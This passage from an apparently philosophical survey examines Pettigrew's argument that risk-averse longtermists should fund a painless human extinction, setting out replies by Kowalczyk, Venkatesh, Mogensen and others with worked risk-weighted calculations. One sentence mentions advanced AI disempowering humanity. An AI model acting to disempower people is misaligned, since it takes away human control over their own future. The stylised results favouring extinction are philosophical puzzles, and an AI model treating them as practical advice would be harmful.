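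The likelihoods cause more trouble, because here they depend on what the parent will do. Suppose we leave out the tilt and weight each child's attitude by the probability that the child will exist. The pooled attitude then favours waiting once the parent is more than about 67% sure that she will have the child early, but favours having the child early as she becomes convinced that she will wait. Adding a tilt changes the probability at which this switch happens but does not prevent it.

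This instability hardly affects Pettigrew's donor. The gift changes the probability of extinction by only one in a hundred thousand, so the probability of each possible population is almost the same whichever charity gets the money. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's puzzle therefore damages the principle in general more than this use of it, unless small gifts can greatly change how cautious future people will be. The instability would fully affect a ruler who could decide alone whether humanity survives.

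The donor still has a problem with the weights. Averaging risk functions already gave a small risk-neutral minority great influence over the donor's choice, and a bold minority has far more. If nearly all the weight goes to the cautious function x^1.5 and the rest to the bold function √x, the Quiet End Foundation ranks below the status quo once the bold share exceeds roughly one part in 18,000. The people of the long happy future could not reverse the ranking by themselves, since that future has a probability of only one in a hundred thousand. One bold person in every ten thousand in the middling future would be enough, unless the tilt towards caution took away nearly all their weight.

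Pooling also counts the attitudes of people who will never exist. If the parent has the timid child, the bold child's attitude to risk still helped determine what she should have done. In *Utilitarianism and risk*, Pettigrew bases his view on whether we can justify a risk attitude to the people our choice affects. Nobody will have to justify anything to a child who is never born, so it is hard to see why that child's attitude should count. The published article of 2024 omits the three clauses and refers only to aggregating the attitudes of everyone who will be affected. That avoids consulting merely possible people, but it brings back the puzzle of the two children.

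### Attitudes that do not depend on the choice

The puzzles disappear if the risk attitude stays the same whatever one chooses. In a note, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh mention that one might use only the attitudes of people alive now, or only those of people who will exist whatever we do, but they don't argue against either idea. For choices about the distant future, the two ideas are nearly equivalent, because few people born centuries from now would exist under every option.

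Using present attitudes would give the parent a consistent answer in both cases. It would also suit Pettigrew's argument, since the evidence that most people are risk-averse comes from present people. But the reason for consulting other people was that we should not impose our own attitude on those who will bear the risk. In Pettigrew's long futures, with ten billion people alive at a time and lives of a hundred years, those alive today would make up fewer than one in ten million of the people affected. A longtermist who gives everyone's welfare equal weight would need to explain why only this group has a say about risk.

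Buchak's cautious default for people whose attitudes we do not know is more promising, because it is the same for every option. At about her limit of reasonable caution, the gamble on the early child is worth 17, so the parent should wait, and the suburb beats the city by 22 to 17. Strictly, the default does not cover these two cases, because the parent knows what each child would be like and Buchak tells us to use people's own attitudes when we know them. But such knowledge is rare, and nobody has it about people living thousands of years from now.

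In discussing extinction, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh allow that such a default might be required for choices that affect future people. This leaves open a route from other people's caution to Pettigrew's conclusion, because a donor who adopted the default would be far more cautious than Pettigrew's ranking requires. Anyone who takes this route must still answer Pettigrew's complaint that Buchak's rule is too strong. Buchak drew a different lesson about extinction. Pettigrew reports that, in a 2019 lecture, she argued that we must spend a fixed sum on averting extinction if the alternative is improving the health of present people, but on their health if the alternative is raising the chance of a wonderful long-term future.

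### People who might not exist

Mogensen reaches a similar conclusion about future people in a different way. He argues that to respect people's risk attitudes, we must work out what a gamble is worth to each person and then combine the results. To value a gamble for someone, we need her welfare level in every possible outcome. If she does not exist in some outcomes, she has no welfare level in them, so the gamble has no risk-weighted value for her that we could combine with other people's.

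Expected utility for an individual is undefined in the same way, but this is not a problem for a risk-neutral utilitarian. In a fixed population, the sum of each person's expected welfare equals the expected total, and the expected total is still defined when the population varies. A risk-averse person can also apply a risk function to totals, as Pettigrew does, but Mogensen has already rejected that procedure because of the case of Afryea and Beom-seok.

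Mogensen's argument depends only on uncertainty about who will exist, not on differences in people's attitudes to risk. In Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's cases, by contrast, the parent's choice settles which child will exist, and the problem arises because the children's attitudes to risk differ. Mogensen's problem is therefore the more serious of the two for Pettigrew's donor, who cannot guarantee that anyone will exist in the distant future.

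One possible solution is to give non-existence a welfare level of zero. Some philosophers accept this, but Mogensen finds it incredible that people who do not exist could have a level of anything measurable, including height or weight.

Another is to value each possible population on the assumption that it exists, by adding up what the gamble is then worth to each of its members, and to apply the risk function to those values. Mogensen answers with a case that he credits to Timothy Luke Williamson. Three states are equally likely, and everyone has the risk function r(x) = x²:

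| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Beom-seok | does not exist | 0 | 10 |
| Csaba | 0 | 0 | does not exist |

Each state contains a different population, with totals of 4, 10 and 10, and the gamble is worth 4 + (2/3)² × 6, or about 6.67. Now suppose that Csaba also exists in state 3, with a life worth 1, and nothing else changes. This seems to improve the gamble, if it makes any difference. But states 2 and 3 now contain the same three people, so the method treats them as a single event. Within that event, Afryea and Beom-seok each face an even chance of 10 or 0, worth 2.5 to each of them, and Csaba's prospect is worth 0.25. The event is therefore worth 5.25 and the whole gamble only about 4.56, so adding a worthwhile life has made the gamble look worse. This happens because the method merges outcomes before applying the risk function, which changes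 nothing in expected utility theory but distorts the values in Buchak's theory.

The remaining option is to respect the risk attitudes only of people who are certain to exist, and to treat what happens to everyone else as an impersonal matter. Mogensen considers this perfectly reasonable, and notes that the non-identity problem already supports such a view. If we bring about a generation with poor but worthwhile lives instead of a better-off one, we seem to have broken no duty to anybody, so our reason for choosing otherwise must be impersonal. But this option makes respect for risk attitudes largely irrelevant to the long-run future.

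Not everyone accepts that the reason is impersonal. In *Risking Future Generations*, Kumar (2018) argues that a policy that puts future people's interests at risk often wrongs those people. He draws on T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject. Kumar also objects that, because duties to particular people normally take priority over other reasons, treating our reasons about future people as impersonal would give present people absolute priority. Mogensen replies that this may only show that we have misjudged the priority of those duties. If Kumar is right, we may owe future people a justification for the risks we impose on them, but we would still need to know whose attitude to risk the justification should satisfy when our choice determines which people will exist.

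## The four futures and the two planets: does risk aversion favour extinction?

The case of the two children casts doubt only on using the risk attitudes of the people a choice affects. In Pettigrew's first argument, donors use their own risk attitudes, so the case does not affect it. A donor may be cautious, or may think that choices affecting future people call for something like Buchak's cautious default. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh therefore suppose that the donor is strongly risk-averse and has a broadly utilitarian view of value, and ask what such a person ought to do.

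They arrange the possible futures in two columns:

| Humanity survives | Humanity dies out |
|---|---|
| Long happy | |
| Middling | Extinction |
| Long miserable | |

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh borrow the bottom row from Winston Churchill, who wrote in 1931 of a future so bad that a collision with a wandering star might be "a merciful deliverance". Pettigrew's donor avoids that row by moving probability from the left column to the right. They point out that one could instead move it up the left column.

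### Working directly against misery

Suppose a donor can cut the probability of the long miserable future by some fixed amount. On every risk attitude, it is better to move that probability to a middling or happy future than to extinction. The gamble's value is the value of its worst outcome plus three weighted improvements: from misery to extinction, from extinction to a middling future, and from a middling future to a happy one. The weight on each improvement is r of the probability of getting at least that far. Moving probability from misery to extinction raises only the first of these three probabilities. Moving it to a middling future raises the first two, and moving it to a happy future raises all three. Since r always rises with probability, each of these moves gives the gamble a higher value than the one before.

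For Pettigrew's donor, with r(x) = x^1.5, this advantage is surprisingly small. Moving 10⁻¹² of probability from misery to extinction gains about 15 million units, and moving it to the long happy future instead gains only about 47,000 more. A risk-neutral donor would gain twice as much from moving it to the long happy future as from moving it to extinction.

Direct work has a bigger advantage. It can make the miserable future less likely without making the good futures less likely too. A gift to the Quiet End Foundation adds 10⁻⁵ to the probability of extinction, but only about one part in ten million of that comes from the miserable future, and nearly all the rest comes from the middling one. The gift therefore cuts the probability of misery by about 10⁻¹², and the damage to better futures cancels about 40% of the benefit. Direct work without that damage would do as much good if it cut the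 probability of misery by about 6 × 10⁻¹³.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest working against permanent totalitarianism, or against factory farming, war and poverty. They expect such work to be more feasible than ending humanity, and to benefit people alive now. However, they say only that it might be more effective, and they give no figures for how much each approach achieves per pound, which the comparison depends on. The target looks modest, since 6 × 10⁻¹³ is only six millionths of the miserable future's original probability. But a reform that prevents a tyranny this century may do nothing to prevent one in half a million years, while extinction rules out every later tyranny. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh acknowledge that these threats could return.

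Some direct work also has a side effect that this donor would regret. Preventing wars presumably makes extinction less likely, and on Pettigrew's figures the cautious donor counts a 10⁻⁵ reduction in the probability of extinction as a loss of about 9 million units. Peace work would have to reduce the danger of misery enough to outweigh that loss. In his January 2022 draft, Pettigrew adds that attempts to make the future safe can backfire. For example, research meant to prepare for dangerous viruses can give someone the means to threaten whole societies.

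In the later version of his paper, Pettigrew anticipates something close to the first objection. He supposes that the Happy Future Fund spends part of each gift on improving whatever future arrives, and replies that the Quiet End Foundation could do the same. On his figures, both charities then roughly double the probability of the long happy future and divide that of the miserable one by some number n. With r(x) = x^1.5, the Happy Future Fund overtakes the Quiet End Foundation almost as soon as n starts to rise. With r(x) = x^1.7, the Quiet End Foundation stays ahead until n is nearly 5, and with r(x) = x² it is still ahead when n is 9. He infers that very cautious longtermists would have to shift their efforts dramatically towards improving the future before the Happy Future Fund became the better choice.

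Both charities make the same improvement, so this variation tests only whether to raise or lower the probability of extinction afterwards. The improvement itself matters far more: with r(x) = x² and n = 2, halving the probability of misery gains about a trillion units, and then raising the probability of extinction adds about 8 million. No real gift could halve the probability of misery, but less than a hundred-thousandth of the same improvement would add as much as raising the probability of extinction does. Making misery less likely would also weaken the case for extinction. At an exponent of 1.5, the donor would stop preferring the Quiet End Foundation to the status quo once the probability of misery had fallen from one in ten million to about one in 24 million.

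### Is a quiet end possible?

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that any charity could bring about the peaceful, painless end that Pettigrew stipulates. Too many people want children, or want sex that may lead to them, for humanity to die out by choice. Even Les Knight, who founded the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, expects to fail, because everyone would have to comply and nobody could conceive by accident. Many people also think that groups with high birth rates would eventually reverse any voluntary decline, although Kowalczyk and Venkatesh cite an argument against this.

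Realistic attempts would therefore be violent or destructive, and would harm people who never agreed to them. If an attempt fell short, the survivors might live on a damaged planet, or in a world too hostile for people to cooperate on improving it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add that advanced AI might disempower humanity without ending it. So an attempt to move probability across the table could also move some of it down to the bottom row.

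On Pettigrew's figures, even very small side effects of this kind can cancel the donor's gain. Suppose an attempt changes the probabilities as a gift to the Quiet End Foundation does, but also moves a little probability from the middling future to the miserable one. At an exponent of 1.5, the gain disappears once this extra amount reaches about 6 × 10⁻¹³, or one part in 17 million of what the attempt adds to extinction. Beyond about 10⁻¹², the attempt makes misery more likely overall and the good futures less likely, so it is worse than doing nothing on every risk attitude. A donor who thought misery more probable to begin with could accept a larger side effect in absolute terms, but an attempt that raised the danger of misery by more than about ten parts in a million would still undo the whole reduction in that danger.

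This objection concerns the available means. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh concede in a note that, for all they have said, extinction sooner might be better than extinction later if those were our options, but they deny that those are our options. That is enough to defeat Pettigrew's first argument as practical advice. One of its premises is that a moderately cautious donor in our "current evidential and historical situation" does best by giving to the Quiet End Foundation, and this is false if no such foundation could exist.

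It is less clear that this answers the challenge to longtermists. Anyone who thinks it would be wrong to hasten even a painless end will not be reassured that no painless end is available. Even given the two objections, the cautious donor still ranks the Happy Future Fund below doing nothing. The objections favour improving the long-run future over prolonging it, and Pettigrew's definition of longtermism includes both.

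### Doom Twice or Once?

Humanity also has reasons to delay extinction that do not depend on how well the future is likely to go. If it survives, it can learn more about the value of its future, and it may become able to prevent disasters elsewhere in the cosmos. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh admit that Buchak's theory can undermine both reasons. Decision theorists already knew that the theory can lead people to turn down free information, which Buchak defends by arguing that information is sometimes misleading. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh show that the theory can also lead people to turn down a useful ability.

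In their deliberately unrealistic example, there are two inhabited planets, ours and a nearby one. There is a 30% probability that all civilisations become dystopias and a 70% probability that they all become utopias. Humanity can end itself now, or wait to see whether it can develop a technology for reaching the other planet and preventing civilisation there. The technology is as likely as not to be feasible. A utopia is worth 100, a dystopia −100 and an empty planet 0, and the value of an outcome is the sum over both planets. With r(x) = x², the results are:

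| Course of action | Possible totals | Value |
|---|---|---|
| End ours now | −100 (30%), 100 (70%) | −2 |
| Wait, then end ours and, if possible, the other | −100 (15%), 0 (50%), 100 (35%) | −15.5 |
| End both for certain (not available) | 0 | 0 |
| Spare both | −200 (30%), 200 (70%) | −4 |

Civilisation on a single planet is worth −2, so humanity would prefer an empty planet to the gamble. It would therefore want to end both civilisations, but a 50% chance of being able to do so makes waiting much worse than going extinct now.

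With r(x) = x², waiting comes out worse than going extinct now. If humanity ends itself now, the probability of a utopia on the other planet is 70%, and so is the probability of doing better than a dystopia there. Waiting raises the probability of doing better than a dystopia to 85%, which adds about 23 points. But it lowers the probability of a utopia to 35%, which subtracts about 37 points, because the weight on the best outcome falls from 0.49 to 0.12. Waiting would be better only if the technology were more than about 97% likely to work. Among power functions, the puzzle arises for exponents between about 1.94 and 3.3. Below that range, the gamble on one planet is worth taking, and above it, fear of dystopia makes waiting better. Buchak's limit of reasonable caution, about 2.6, falls inside the range.

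Pettigrew defends Buchak's theory against a related objection in his January 2022 draft. Sheila, the birdwatcher, faces her original choice on Monday and a similar one on Tuesday, when the gamble pays off exactly if Monday's does not. If she takes the safe option both times, she sees 98 species, but taking both gambles would have guaranteed her 100. Pettigrew replies that if she knows on Monday about Tuesday's choice, she will realise that taking the first gamble will lead her to take the second, and so she will take both.

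Foresight does not help in the case of the two planets, because humanity already foresees that it will use the technology if it works. By then, ending the other civilisation will be worth 0 and sparing it −2. But judged from the start, a plan to wait, end only our own civilisation and never use the technology is worth −2, the same as going extinct now. Waiting is worse than going extinct now only because humanity cannot rely on its later self to keep to that plan. The implication is harder to excuse than the refusal of free information because, as Kowalczyk and Venkatesh note, waiting for a new option carries no risk of being misled.

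Kowalczyk and Venkatesh use the case to separate a concern about risk from a concern about suffering. The philosopher Bernard Williams suggested that if we grasped all the suffering in the world and let it guide us, "surely we would annihilate the planet, if we could", and other planets like it. Someone with this concern about suffering has a reason to delay extinction, because waiting cuts the chance of a dystopia on the other planet from 30% to 15%. A moderately risk-averse person would choose extinction now, leaving that chance at 30%.

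Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this is a weighty reason to abandon Buchak's theory. Their case against hastening extinction does not depend on the answer. The strange result comes from the same rank-dependent weights that allow for Sheila's caution about a single trip. The example is also a problem for Pettigrew's critics, because people who accept the theory may be unmoved by the familiar argument that humanity should survive to keep its options open.

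### Other replies to Pettigrew's conclusion

Mogensen gives the fullest other reply, but he addresses the argument from other people's risk attitudes. He concludes that if respect for those attitudes inclines anyone towards voluntary extinction, it may be only people who reject consequentialism. A consequentialist who is risk-averse themselves could agree and still prefer the Quiet End Foundation.

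Two more general arguments would apply to that donor if they worked. In *Risk aversion and the long run*, Thoma (2019) argues that, on common assumptions, rational agents are guided by their attitudes to whole courses of action over time, and that Buchak's theory then recommends almost the same choices as expected utility theory. In *Longtermism and social risk-taking*, Stefánsson argues that a cautious planner who takes the long view should accept more risks. His example is a treatment that is equally likely to lower a patient's well-being by one unit or raise it by two. With r(x) = x², treating one patient is worth −0.25, so a cautious doctor would refuse. Across a hundred patients whose results are independent, the expected gain is 50 units and the chance of an overall loss is only 0.04%, so the same doctor should treat them all.

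Neither argument transfers easily to Pettigrew's donor. The hundred treatments are safer together because bad results for some patients are offset by good results for others. But humanity has only one long-run future, and the result of every gift to either charity depends on it. Combining gifts does not change Pettigrew's ranking of the two charities, which holds even for a donation a thousand times as effective. Stefánsson also assumes a population of fixed size, so his argument does not cover choices about whether humanity survives.
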